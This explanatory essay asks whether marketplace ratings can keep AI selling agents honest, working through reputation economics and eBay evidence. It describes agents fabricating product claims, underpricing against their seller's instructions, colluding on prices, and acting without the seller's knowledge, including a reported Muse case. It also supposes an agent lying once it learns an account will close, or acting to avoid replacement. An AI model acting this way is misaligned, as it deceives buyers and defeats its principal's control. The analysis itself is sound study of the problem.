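# Can Marketplace Ratings Keep AI Agents Honest When They Sell for People?

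## How marketplace ratings work and what an AI selling agent changes

An online marketplace, such as eBay, Amazon's marketplace, Facebook Marketplace, Airbnb or Uber, is a website or app where people and firms sell to buyers they have never met. Nearly every marketplace asks its users to rate one another after a trade. Its rules for collecting, combining and displaying that feedback make up its reputation system. Buyers often pay before they have handled the goods, and they have little to judge them by except photographs, a description and what earlier customers reported.

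Sellers have begun to use AI selling agents, programs that use a language model to list goods, negotiate, answer buyers or handle refunds. Reputation systems developed around human sellers, who lose income when their ratings fall, but an AI agent has no income to lose. An ordinary sale shows why that might matter.

### A used laptop, from listing to rating

Suppose someone is selling a three-year-old laptop for $400. The seller knows the battery lasts fifty minutes and the fan rattles when the machine gets hot, but the buyer sees only five photographs and two lines of text.

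The first difficulty is that buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones before they buy, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose buyers would pay $400 for a laptop with a sound battery and $300 for one with a worn battery, and half the laptops on the site have worn batteries. Buyers who cannot tell which is which will offer about $350. An owner of a sound laptop who won't accept less than $370 then withdraws it, which raises the share of laptops with worn batteries and pushes offers towards $300. George Akerlof described this process in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), in which hidden information prevents trades that would have benefited both sides.

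A different problem begins once the buyer has paid. The seller can spend $12 on a padded box or put the laptop in a thin envelope, post it today or next week, or keep the money and post nothing. This is moral hazard, the temptation to cut effort or cheat when the other side cannot see it. The battery was already worn before the seller listed the laptop, but the seller decides how to pack the laptop after the sale.

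Once the laptop arrives, the buyer learns some of what the seller knew. The battery's condition becomes clear within a day or two, so in this respect the laptop is an experience good, meaning the buyer learns its quality by using it. But suppose the price included $40 for a motherboard repair. The laptop works, but it might have worked just as well without the repair, and the buyer cannot find out. A service like that is a credence good, meaning the buyer cannot judge its quality even afterwards. Most real purchases mix the two, and a buyer's rating can only reflect the part the buyer could judge. It also cannot reflect faults that appear after the feedback period, which on eBay is sixty days.

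### What a rating is for, and the forms it takes

*Designing Online Marketplaces*, by Luca, describes two purposes of ratings. They help people choose whom to deal with, and they create incentives for quality by making a trader's behaviour more public. The first purpose addresses adverse selection, and the second addresses moral hazard.

The same rating helps buyers choose sellers and gives sellers a reason to behave well, but either effect can work without the other. If carelessness were a fixed trait that no penalty would alter, ratings would still steer buyers away from careless sellers. If sellers were instead all alike and all tempted to save $12 on the box, past ratings wouldn't help buyers choose among them. The prospect of a bad rating could still get sellers to pack the laptop properly, provided the future sales at stake were worth more than the $12. A person selling one old laptop,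 with no plans to sell again, has almost no future sales to protect.

Platforms differ a good deal in how they collect and show feedback. An eBay buyer leaves a positive, neutral or negative rating and may add stars for particular aspects of the sale. eBay then calculates a feedback score, which is positives minus negatives, and a percentage, which is positives divided by the sum of positives and negatives. Neutral ratings count toward neither. A seller with 992 positives and 8 negatives has a score of 984 and a percentage of 99.2. Because the score grows mainly with the number of sales, the percentage is the better guide to how often buyers were unhappy. Uber and many shopping sites use one to five stars instead.

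In a one-sided system, only buyers' ratings of sellers count. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace leave no feedback, and since 2008 eBay has allowed sellers to leave buyers only positive feedback or none. Airbnb has kept a two-sided system because guests can damage a flat and hosts can misdescribe one. But each side may soften its review for fear of a bad one in return. Luca explains that Airbnb responded by withholding both reviews until both parties have written one or the review period has ended. Luca also suggests private ratings, which only the platform sees and can use to sort search results.

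Ratings also differ in what they cover. A product review on Amazon is about a model of laptop, so it doesn't show whether the particular one for sale has a dying battery. A seller rating is about the account that sold it, and combines the accuracy of the listing, the tone of the messages, the packing and the refund. Many platforms also award badges, such as eBay's Top Rated Seller or Airbnb's Superhost, to accounts that meet set thresholds. Facebook Marketplace now shows an AI-written summary at the top of a seller's profile that, according to Meta (2026), the platform's owner, covers the seller's listing history and ratings.

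### What marketplaces let AI agents do

Sellers have handed the writing of listings to AI more widely than any other task. Digital Watch's *eBay uses AI to attract more marketplace sellers* reported that more than 10 million eBay sellers had used the company's AI tools to create over 200 million listings, at a rate of about 500,000 a day. The tool fills in the item's details, but if it misidentifies the item, the seller has to delete the wrong details and start again, according to *Magical Listing Revisited*, a post on the trade blog Value Added Resource. Facebook Marketplace has a similar feature, which drafts a listing from photographs and suggests a price based on similar items nearby.

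eBay and Facebook differ on whether AI can send replies to buyers. When eBay introduced AI replies in August 2025, the software drafted an answer for the seller to edit, send or dismiss. eBay's guidance for Australian sellers limits the drafts to item details and shipping, and excludes prices and offers. Facebook's version, which Meta announced in March 2026, can also send the reply. The seller turns it on and previews the wording while creating the listing. After that, it answers buyers who ask whether the item is available, with no human involved.

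Amazon's tool covers a wider range of tasks. In September 2025, Amazon announced a version of its Seller Assistant that can plan and act with the seller's permission. The *Seller Assistant* product page lists inventory, advertising and compliance among its subjects. This is largely back-office work, separate from conversations with buyers.

Haggling by AI has come mostly from a general-purpose product, Muse, a personal agent Meta released in September 2026 that operates a browser and other apps for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* advertises that it can negotiate, and gives "selling a car for more" as one use. It also promises that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions and keeps a complete audit trail, but how often Muse checks depends on the settings. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes how a seller can choose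 "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, after which Muse replies without asking again.

eBay has started to block some outside AI agents, including Muse, from browsing its site, although access was still inconsistent in mid-November (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*). Its user agreement also prohibits bots that place orders without human review, but that clause concerns buying. eBay offers its own tools for selling.

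Refunds and returns make ratings harder to interpret, because the AI involved may belong to the platform. Morton (2026), in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, reports that eBay's assistant pushes buyers who complain that an item is "not as described" towards saying that they changed their minds, which puts their return protection at risk. A buyer who loses a refund that way may well give the seller a low rating, though the seller had no part in the conversation with the assistant.

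### The parties to a delegated sale

The seller could instead give an AI agent permission to run the laptop sale. The seller uploads the photographs, types "battery not great, want at least $350", and leaves for work. The sale now involves five parties, up from three (buyer, seller and platform). The seller has become a principal, the person for whom an agent acts.

| Party | Information | Control | What it can lose |
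|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The listing, the messages, past ratings; later, the laptop in use | Whether to buy, what rating to leave, whether to claim a refund | The price paid, time |
| Seller (principal) | The laptop's real condition; the agent's messages, if the seller reads them | Instructions, permissions, packing, whether to keep the agent | Money on the sale, the rating, the account |
| AI selling agent | The photographs, notes and messages that reach it | Wording, offers and refunds, within its permissions | No savings, name or career of its own |
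| Agent's developer | Test results, and perhaps usage logs | Training, default behaviour, built-in limits | Customers, the firm's good name, possibly lawsuits |
| Platform | Listings, complaints and ratings across all accounts | Rules, display of ratings, access for agents, suspensions | Fees, buyers' trust in the site |

When people sell their own laptops, they usually write the listing themselves and know the laptop's condition. If a seller writes "battery in good condition" about a battery that lasts fifty minutes, the seller is either lying or has forgotten. An AI agent selling the laptop for them has never handled it, and may describe the battery as good because laptop listings usually include such a claim. The seller could correct the claim but may never read it, in which case the buyer gets a false description that no person decided to write.

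An AI selling agent also adds a second moral hazard problem, because the seller isn't watching the agent and the buyer still can't watch the seller pack the box. An audit trail helps only sellers who read it, and the agent appeals to sellers because they don't have to monitor it.

Past ratings also become somewhat less useful for choosing a seller. If a seller earned two hundred good ratings by answering messages in person, those ratings are weak evidence of how an agent that recently took over will behave. Even if the seller has used the same agent throughout, its developer can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the seller's rating.

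Some of the five parties may be the same company. Meta owns Facebook Marketplace and makes Muse, and eBay built the tool that writes its sellers' listings. A platform that also makes the selling software designs the ratings that might expose that software's faults. It also has more data than any outside developer with which to find those faults, so the overlap could either help or hinder finding them.

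### Three kinds of misaligned conduct

Misaligned conduct here means behaviour by an AI selling agent that its principal did not want, or that wrongs buyers or third parties, whether or not the principal gains. It takes three forms, which differ in who is harmed.

The agent may cheat the buyer for the seller's benefit. For example, it might advertise a "new battery" and get $400 for a laptop that would have sold for $300 with an honest description. Advertising an attribute the product does not have is called fabrication. Some sellers would be horrified by this and others quietly pleased. An agent that lies because a dishonest seller told it to is obedient but still misaligned. Reputation systems exist to deal with this kind of conduct. They have a fair chance with a dead battery, because the buyer finds out, but very little chance with the motherboard repair, which the buyer is unlikely to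 discover.

The agent may also harm its own seller. It might accept $280 from the first buyer who pushes, after being told to get at least $350, which costs the seller at least $70. It might also reveal the seller's lowest price or refund anyone who complains. The buyer gets a bargain from a pleasant, responsive agent and may well leave five stars. That rating is sincere and accurately reflects how the buyer fared, but it doesn't measure how well the agent served the seller.

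Human sellers can also buy goodwill with discounts, but they pay for the discounts and keep the goodwill, so they have reason to weigh one against the other. An agent neither pays for the discount nor benefits from the goodwill. If a developer tuned an agent only to maximise ratings, the agent would probably give away its principals' money.

An agent that harms the seller can also displease the buyer. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that Muse agreed to a low price and a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The buyer waited outside, left with nothing and, according to what Muse told the seller, rated him negatively. The buyer had believed he was writing to the seller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Presumably the buyer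 left the negative rating because of the wasted trip and would not have complained about the low price alone.

Finally, the agent may harm people outside the sale. It may falsely tell the buyer that a rival's identical laptop is stolen, copy another seller's photographs, or agree on a minimum price with other sellers' agents. The rival and the owner of the photographs bought nothing from this seller, so they can't leave a rating on a platform that takes feedback only from the parties to a trade. The buyer can leave one but may not have noticed anything wrong.

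### Three questions about ratings and agents

Whether ratings can keep an AI selling agent honest depends on the answers to three questions. One is whether the seller's incentives carry over to the agent. A bad rating reduces the seller's future sales, but that loss changes the agent's behaviour only if the seller rewrites the instructions or drops the agent, the developer retrains the model, or the agent receives the rating as input and adjusts. Each of these can fail. For example, a seller who never learns why the rating was bad will not know what to rewrite.

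An AI selling agent may also change whom buyers blame for a lie. The rating goes to the seller's account because that is the only thing the buyer can rate on the platform. But buyers may privately hold the software, its maker or the marketplace responsible, and so rate the seller less harshly than one who lied in person. Softer ratings would weaken the incentive for honesty.

Even if the incentive from ratings transferred perfectly to an AI agent, it would affect only the conduct that buyers notice and care about. Making the agent respond more strongly to ratings would not stop it from claiming a repair that never happened or selling its principal's laptop too cheaply. It could make the underpricing worse, because buyers like low prices.

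## Theory: when the prospect of a bad rating keeps a seller honest

A bad rating deters a seller only if it costs more than cheating brings in. Long before online marketplaces existed, economists worked out when this is true, using models of firms whose customers discover quality only after paying. The condition they found is short enough to work through by hand, and it helps show what changes when software does the selling.

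### The honesty condition

Suppose a seller trades once a week and can make an extra g dollars today by cheating, for example by selling a worn battery as new. The buyer then leaves a bad rating with probability p. That rating costs the seller L dollars of profit every week from the next week on, because fewer buyers come or they offer less. The seller values a dollar of next week's profit at δ (delta) dollars today. δ is a little below one, partly because people prefer money sooner and partly because the seller may have stopped trading by then.

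Next week's loss is therefore worth δL today, the following week's δ²L, and so on. The sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … comes to δ/(1 − δ), so the seller stays honest if

g ≤ p · L · δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose cheating gains the seller $20, a bad rating costs it $2 a week for good, and δ is 0.95. The fraction is then 19, so the weekly losses are equivalent to losing $38 today. If cheating leads to a bad rating 30% of the time, the expected loss is $11.40, which is less than the $20 gain, so cheating is profitable. At 60%, the expected loss is $22.80 and cheating is no longer profitable. The break-even chance is about 53%.

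These figures assume that the seller stays in business and that a bad rating keeps causing losses indefinitely. A seller who will leave after five more weeks expects to lose only about $5.16, even with a 60% chance of a bad rating. The loss has to last 41 weeks before it outweighs the $20. The same arithmetic applies if the seller stays but the platform stops showing ratings after six months.

| Chance of a bad rating | How long it reduces profit | Expected loss | Does cheating for $20 pay? |
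|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Indefinitely | $11.40 | Yes |
| 60% | Indefinitely | $22.80 | No |
| 60% | 26 weeks | $16.79 | Yes |
| 60% | 5 weeks | $5.16 | Yes |

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that even perfect communication among buyers is not enough to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, the firm earns nothing extra from future sales and so loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers have to pay the firm somewhat more than cost so that it has future profit to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler quote an earlier version of this idea from Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metal.

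In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a 1980 working paper published in a journal in 1983, Shapiro calculated how large the margin must be to keep a firm honest. The profit on each sale must be at least the interest rate times the amount the firm would save by supplying the worst product it can get away with instead of a good one. A δ of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3% per period, so a $20 saving requires a margin of $1.05. When buyers often fail to notice poor quality, Shapiro divides the interest rate by the probability that they do notice. The required margin rises to $1.75 if they notice 60% of the time, and to $3.51 at 30%. The seller in the example makes $2, which is enough at 60% but too little at 30%.

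Cheaper selling could therefore make ratings a weaker deterrent. If AI agents drew more sellers into a market and competition cut the margin at stake from $2 to $1, the expected loss at 60% would fall to $11.40 and cheating would pay again.

Using p alone in the condition also overstates deterrence, because honest sellers get bad ratings too, such as when a courier crushes a box or a buyer misreads a description. In *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, Dellarocas (2003) modelled an eBay-like system in which deterrence depends on the difference between the chance of a bad outcome when the seller cheats and the chance when the seller makes an effort. If the honest seller in the example receives a bad rating 10% of the time, cheating adds only 50 percentage points, not 60. The expected extra loss drops to $19, so cheating for the $20 gain becomes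 profitable.

Buyers who never leave a rating weaken the deterrent further. Dellarocas gives an example with a patient seller and a 10% rate of accidental failure, where the formula requires buyers to value a good product at about 1.27 times what the seller's effort costs. If only half the dissatisfied buyers leave feedback, that figure doubles to about 2.54. A short record need not weaken the deterrent, though. In the same model, publishing only the latest rating works as well as publishing a seller's whole history, because buyers react more strongly to each rating when there are fewer of them. The six-month case in the table comes out badly because it holds the weekly loss at $2.

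### A known last sale

Suppose everyone knows that a seller will make exactly ten sales. No sale follows the tenth, so a seller who cares only about money will cheat on it, and buyers who understand this will offer only what a bad product is worth. The seller then has no reason to protect its reputation at the ninth sale either, since buyers will expect to be cheated at the tenth however it behaves. The same reasoning applies to the eighth sale, the seventh and so on back to the first. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, shows that this happens for any fixed number of sales, however large.

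An uncertain end weakens the incentive to be honest much less than a known one. If a seller has a 5% chance of stopping each week and never knows which week will be the last, that chance alone gives a δ of 0.95, and the honesty condition applies as before. The seller may stop being honest after learning the end date if buyers don't know it, as when someone has already decided to close an account.

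Cabral also describes a solution that relies on buyers being unsure what type of seller they face. Suppose some sellers always deliver good products and the rest do so only when it is profitable. A seller of the second type can then profit from imitating the first for a while, because one bad product would reveal its type and lower every later price. It still makes no effort on its last sale, but it makes an effort on earlier ones, and it tries harder the better its reputation already is.

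Whether a seller keeps making an effort depends on what other kind of seller buyers think it might be. If the alternative to a calculating seller is a hopeless one, whose products never work, a single success proves that the seller is not hopeless. Further successes can't improve its reputation, so it stops making an effort. Effort continues if sellers can change from one type to the other, because buyers then keep needing new evidence. Buyers may be similarly unsure about an AI agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months, but this helps only if whoever controls the agent's behavior cares what buyers conclude.

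### Starting again under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating cannot return to the same industry under another name, but online sellers often can. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a model of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, sellers with worse records are more likely to leave and may come back under a new identity.

A seller who can open a new account need not lose more from a bad rating than it costs to start again. If opening an account and regaining buyers' trust costs $10, a seller facing a $38 loss from a bad rating will start again instead. A 60% chance of a bad rating then deters only cheating worth less than about $6. To deter cheating worth $20, starting again must cost at least $35. Cabral shows that this cost can come from advertising or a period of low introductory prices instead of a fee, provided buyers trust only sellers who have gone through it.

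Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled a whole market in which anyone can take a new name for free. People meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, while someone who cheats a cooperator earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Some players leave every round, and newcomers replace them. Established players would like to treat newcomers well, but then a cheat could take a new name and be treated well too.

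A convention that newcomers "pay their dues" keeps order. Established players cheat them some of the time, and the newcomers put up with it because the bad treatment stops once they have a record. This makes a clean record worth keeping, but it harms newcomers who have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. On a marketplace, the dues are often lower prices for new sellers. Dellarocas gets a similar result by designing the rating system so that every new seller starts with the worst possible profile and nobody gains by becoming new again.

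Charging for accounts avoids mistreating newcomers, but a fee high enough to stop a wealthy cheat will keep out some poorer sellers who would have been honest. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per marketplace, with cryptography to hide which identifier belongs to whom. For AI selling agents, the identifier would have to belong to the person or firm in charge, because anyone can start another copy of the software.

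### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

So far the gain from cheating has been a fixed $20. But an account with thousands of good ratings gets more prepaid orders than one with three, so its owner could steal more. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) built a model in which a better reputation raises both the gain from cheating and the future income a cheater loses. They had autonomous AI agents in mind, particularly those that trade on blockchains, where a registry can give an agent a lasting identifier without tying it to a known person.

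Reputation in the model has a level (how good the ratings are) and a depth (how much evidence supports them). Together they determine v, the volume of business that buyers entrust to the agent, which ranges from 0 to 1 in the simulations. An agent with excellent ratings but almost no history gets little business.

An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of that business. A dishonest one takes a larger share, θ, and then pays a reset cost κR to restart from a poor reputation. The platform may also require a stake, a deposit of κS per unit of business that an agent forfeits if it cheats. (Experimenters have tested a similar device, the warrant, which a seller stakes on a particular claim.) The model assumes that staking also costs honest agents an amount a per unit staked, because they could have used the money elsewhere.

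Looking at a single period, and ignoring what honest agents spend on quality, cheating brings in more than honesty when

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

Suppose cheating captures 80% of the business, the honest fee is 10% and the reset cost is 0.1. Without a stake, the bracketed term is 0.7 and cheating is more profitable once v exceeds 0.14. With a stake of 0.5 and an opportunity cost of 0.05, the bracketed term falls to 0.225 and the threshold rises to 0.44. In the simulations of Gatta and colleagues, v is the square root of level times depth. An agent with a rating level of 0.9 would therefore cross the lower threshold at a depth of 0.02 and the higher one at 0.22.

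On this test, the most trusted accounts are the most dangerous. A single period leaves out the future, though, and the future is where reputation does its work. The full dynamic analysis includes it, and the picture often reverses. When reputation changes slowly and a cheat has to restart from the bottom, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation only if

(θ − κS)(1 − β) − f + aκS

is positive, where β is the weight on the next period, the same thing as δ above. With the numbers just given and a β of 0.95, the expression equals −0.06, so the temptation falls as reputation grows. Adding the stake leaves it at −0.06, because in this example the stake's opportunity cost exactly cancels its effect on how temptation varies with reputation. If a cheat restarts with a v of 0.01, as in the simulations, honesty pays at every level of reputation. An agent at the very top would make about 0.7 by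 cheating and starting over, against 2 from collecting its 10% fee indefinitely.

The danger returns under other parameters, such as those in one set of simulations by Gatta and colleagues: a fee of 6%, an extractable share of 70%, a reset cost of 0.05 and a β of 0.9. By their formula, without a stake, a top account is worth 0.60 if it stays honest and about 0.66 if it cheats once and starts again. A small account with a v of 0.2 is worth 0.12 if honest and about 0.10 if dishonest. Cheating therefore becomes the better choice above a v of about 0.45. This result comes from thin margins and impatience, and a large enough stake removed it in the simulations. The formula is less reliable when reputation changes quickly, because temptation can then rise over part of the range of v and fall over the rest.

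Forcing a cheat to start again with no record generally deterred cheating more than leaving the account open with a lower score, because a long record keeps much of its value after one bad rating. A larger stake also discourages cheating, but it reduces how much effort honest agents find worthwhile.

### From the seller's loss to the agent's choice

Gatta and colleagues treat the agent and whoever controls it as a single forward-looking decision-maker. In the laptop sale they are separate, so the seller's expected loss of $22.80 has to influence the agent's choices through its instructions, its memory, its training or the threat of replacement. One of these might be enough if it works well. But if the agent's choices reflected the whole $20 gain and only 80% of the loss, the deterrent would be $18.24, less than the gain, and the honesty condition would fail.

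That imbalance is quite likely, because the agent learns the sale price at once and in dollars, while a rating may arrive weeks later and without a reason. An agent that adjusts to results will therefore tend to get better information about what sells than about what annoys buyers.

The most direct way for a seller to keep an agent honest is to instruct it. An instruction such as "Claim nothing about the laptop that I haven't told you" takes a few seconds to write and applies to every later sale. It works only if the seller foresees the problem and the model reliably follows it, and a seller who wants to be sure has to read what the agent writes.

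A rating system can deter a seller from writing a lie but still give the same seller too little financial reason to check an agent's listings for lies. Suppose the agent invents a selling point in one listing out of twenty, and each invention brings in the same $20 and carries the same 60% chance of a bad rating. Bad ratings then cost the seller an average of $22.80 per invention, for a net loss of $2.80, or 14 cents per listing when spread over all twenty. For a seller who values their time at $10 an hour, checking is financially worthwhile only if it takes less than about fifty seconds per listing. If the chance of a bad rating is 30%, each invention earns the seller $8.60 on average, which gives the seller a financial reason not to check at all.

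The seller might not have to do this work if the agent received its ratings and corrected itself. The software would have to store each rating with the listing and messages that led to it, because a language model does not otherwise remember earlier conversations. A score alone is little help. If a seller with 992 positive and 8 negative ratings receives another negative one, the score falls from 99.2% to 99.1%, which does not show which sentence in which listing was false. A written complaint that the battery was not new is far more useful because it identifies what to change, but whether the agent makes the change depends on its instructions and training.

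Developers could build the seller's loss into training by rewarding an agent for sales and penalising it for bad ratings. If they got the balance exactly right, with a penalty of $38 for every bad rating, the agent would follow the honesty condition and be only as honest as a purely self-interested seller. It would cheat whenever the chance of a bad rating was below about 53%.

A developer can also train an agent to be truthful whether or not lying is profitable. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, which may not be true of software, just as it may not be true of people. But the agent's honesty would then come from its training, and ratings would mainly check whether the training had worked.

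Fear of dismissal makes an employee behave better, but the prospect of replacement changes an AI agent's conduct only if its training has led it to act to avoid being replaced, a tendency that developers have good reasons not to want. Otherwise, replacement only swaps one agent for another, and it takes data to tell which is better. Suppose a truthful agent draws bad ratings on 2% of sales and one that makes up claims draws them on 5%. A seller who switches after four bad ratings in a hundred sales will drop the truthful agent about one time in seven and keep the untruthful one about one time in four. Replacement is more promising when the decision is made by a developer or platform with data on ten thousand sales, which would almost never confuse the two. It doesn't help if the new agent runs on the same model and has the same fault.

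Still, software could arguably respond to ratings more steadily than people do. A seller who needs rent money on Friday puts little weight on next month. If δ drops from 0.95 to 0.9, the expected loss at 60% falls from $22.80 to $10.80, and a seller who was honest last week has a reason to cheat. An agent has no rent to pay and can give the future the same weight in every sale. It also doesn't get tired or take offence at a rude buyer.

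The last sale may also matter less. Unravelling requires a decision-maker who knows the end is near and acts on it. An agent that follows the same policy for every seller would describe the last laptop as carefully as the first, even if the seller plans to close the account tomorrow. The agent's developer stays in business after the seller leaves, so it could in principle have a long-term reason to keep the agent honest even when someone is selling a single laptop. However, buyers rate the seller's account, so the developer loses business only if people trace the bad ratings back to its product.

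Consistent behavior also doesn't help if the agent is consistently dishonest. A person who exaggerates in a weak moment misleads one buyer, but an agent that has learned to call every battery new, on an account with thirty sales a week where ratings take two weeks to arrive, will have misled sixty buyers before the first complaint. And an agent capable of working out the honesty condition for itself might conclude, as a calculating person would, that it gains more by lying once it learns that the account closes tomorrow.

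## Field evidence that ratings change what human sellers do

Under the honesty condition, ratings deter cheating only if a bad rating costs the seller enough future profit. Most of the evidence on whether bad ratings do this, and on how sellers respond, comes from eBay, where researchers could read sellers' records on public pages. Ratings can improve a marketplace by leading buyers to choose different sellers, sellers to treat buyers better, or bad sellers to leave. Some of these effects depend on the seller's motives more than others do, so an AI selling agent could weaken one without weakening another.

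### What buyers pay for a good record

Simply comparing prices can't show what a good record is worth, because sellers with long records also tend to write better listings, answer questions better and stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, reviewed fifteen earlier studies and found conflicting results. In one, golf-club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned about $46 more per sale than newcomers, over 10% of the average price, while negative comments made no difference. In another, a third negative comment lowered the price of collectible coins by 11%.

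Resnick and colleagues avoided the problem by running an experiment. One of them, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. He put together matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair under his usual identity and the other under a new identity with no history, assigning them at random. Shipping, billing and payment were the same for both. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots from the established identity, by 8.1% of the selling price.

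Swanson ran every sale himself, so better service cannot explain the premium. The experiment shows that buyers paid more when the seller had a long record, but not whether the premium made Swanson behave any better. Because it compared a long record with no record, it also measures what a seller loses by starting again under a new name. That loss is about $2 on a $25 lot, until the new account builds its own record.

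A smaller experiment tested the effect of bad ratings by comparing fairly new sellers with and without one or two negatives. The negatives had no effect on what buyers would pay, which surprised the researchers. The reason may be that eBay's listings then showed only positives minus negatives, so a newcomer with 14 positives and 2 negatives had the same score as one with 12 positives and none. Buyers had to click through to see the difference. eBay added the percentage of positive ratings in 2003, and in an early version of their work on eBay, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that the share of negatives affected prices only after this change.

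Lei (2011), in *Financial Value of Reputation*, studied eBay auctions of invitations to open a Gmail account, which were identical whoever sold them. Sellers who moved from the bottom fifth of the reputation ranking to the next fifth had a 6.2% higher chance of a sale, and buyers valued their invitations 6.1% more. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, but the effect was similar in direction and size to the one in the postcard study. Przepiorka (2013), in *Buyers pay for and sellers invest in a good reputation*, used both losing and winning bids and found that individual buyers traded reputation off against price among the offers they bid on.

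All of this evidence concerns how buyers behave. If Swanson had handed his account to an AI agent, buyers who saw the same record would presumably have kept paying the premium, at least until the ratings changed, so the same amount of money would still have depended on the account's ratings.

### What happens after a first negative

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) tested their model of eBay on the feedback histories of real sellers of laptops, coins and Beanie Babies. On average, a seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller making 100 sales a week would be making about 122 a week after four weeks of growth, or about 72 after four weeks of decline. This loss is much larger than the postcard experiment would suggest, though it applies to sellers who had no earlier negative ratings.

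After a seller's first negative rating, further ones arrived about 25% faster than the first had, and each reduced sales much less. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

Sales seem to have dropped because buyers went elsewhere, and later negatives seem to have arrived faster because sellers made less effort. According to the theory, sellers have less reason to make an effort once a second bad rating would reduce their profit by less than the first did. But the order of events can't rule out other causes. A seller who takes on more orders than they can pack will ship late for months, which could produce the first negative, the later ones and the fall in sales. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller whom someone has already criticised, which would speed up negatives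 even if the seller's conduct didn't change.

The decline before exit has the same weakness. A seller who has decided to close an account may stop trying, as the reasoning about a known last sale predicts, but a seller who falls ill may neglect buyers first and close the account later. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) found a similar decline in another sample. Over three months, the average scores of sellers about to leave fell by roughly 0.5%, or about 0.02 of a star out of five, relative to those of sellers who stayed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study sellers forced to leave for reasons unrelated to their service, such as a platform closing a whole category at short notice.

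If sellers do make less effort after a first negative rating, an AI agent might be an improvement, because sellers can only react this way if they know about the rating. An agent that never receives its ratings would write the next listing the same way it wrote the last, although its owner might still read its messages less carefully.

### eBay's 2008 rule change

A rule change gives better evidence about conduct than the histories of individual sellers, because it affects every seller at once, whatever their circumstances. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, so that buyers could criticise a seller without fear of a bad rating in return. This raised p in the honesty condition, the probability that cheating leads to a bad rating.

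Klein and colleagues needed a measure of sellers' conduct that the new rule did not directly affect. They used the detailed seller ratings that eBay had introduced a year earlier, in which buyers give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay publishes only the averages, so sellers could not identify and punish the buyers who marked them down, even under the old rule. The researchers followed about 15,000 users who had been selling in five categories (laptops, music players, model trains, trading cards, and food and wine), of whom about 5,200 had enough star ratings to analyse.

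The researchers compared each seller with their own earlier record and found that the average score rose by 0.058 from 4.706. Because most eBay sellers score close to five stars, this gain is equivalent to moving from about the 40th percentile of sellers to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.090, while those above it gained 0.032. How quickly sellers improved is less certain, since estimates for the first few months range from 0.017 to 0.041 depending on how the researchers handle the trend over time.

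More generous buyers could have produced the same numbers, so Klein and colleagues checked for this. Scores had hardly moved in the year before the change, which is evidence against a general upward drift. Buyers also kept using the stars about as often as before, so they had not simply moved their complaints to the older rating. The sequence is clearest in that older rating, where the share of positive ratings for users who were mainly sellers fell by about 0.7 percentage points when the rule changed, then recovered. This suggests that buyers first reported existing bad service more honestly, and sellers then improved.

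To find out what sellers could have improved, the researchers read 470 negative comments from before the change.

| Complaint | Share of negative comments |
|---|---|
| Seller communicated badly | 43.0% |
| Nothing was delivered | 38.3% |
| Goods were in bad condition on arrival | 18.1% |
| Delivery took too long | 11.5% |
| Seller overcharged for postage | 4.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some buyers had several complaints. Klein and colleagues argue that most of these faults are easy to fix, which would explain why weak sellers improved instead of leaving. They found no significant rise in the rate at which sellers left, nor any fall in the number of ratings that weak sellers received. But the estimate for sellers leaving is imprecise. About 1.2% left each month just before the change, and the margin of error includes an increase of about a third in that rate.

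### Better conduct or fewer bad sellers

In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) studied the same rule change using eBay's internal records of every electronics sale from July 2007 to July 2009, and reached a different conclusion. Negative ratings fell by half, low star ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. But Hui and colleagues attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers losing trade or leaving, and the rest to better conduct.

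They illustrate the method with two sellers. A careless seller makes 40% of all sales, and 10% of its sales go wrong. A better seller makes the other 60%, and 5% of its sales go wrong, so 7% of all sales go wrong. After a rule change, the careless seller still has a 10% failure rate, but its share of sales has dropped to 20%, while the better seller's failure rate has fallen to 1%. The overall failure rate is now 2.8%, an improvement of 4.2 percentage points.

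If trade had shifted but both sellers had behaved as before, the failure rate would have been 6%, so selection accounts for 1 point of the 4.2-point fall, or 24%. If conduct had improved first, the rate would have fallen to 4.6%, and selection would account for the remaining 1.8 points, or 43%. Neither order is more correct, so Hui and colleagues calculated both, using the three months before the change and the three months after it.

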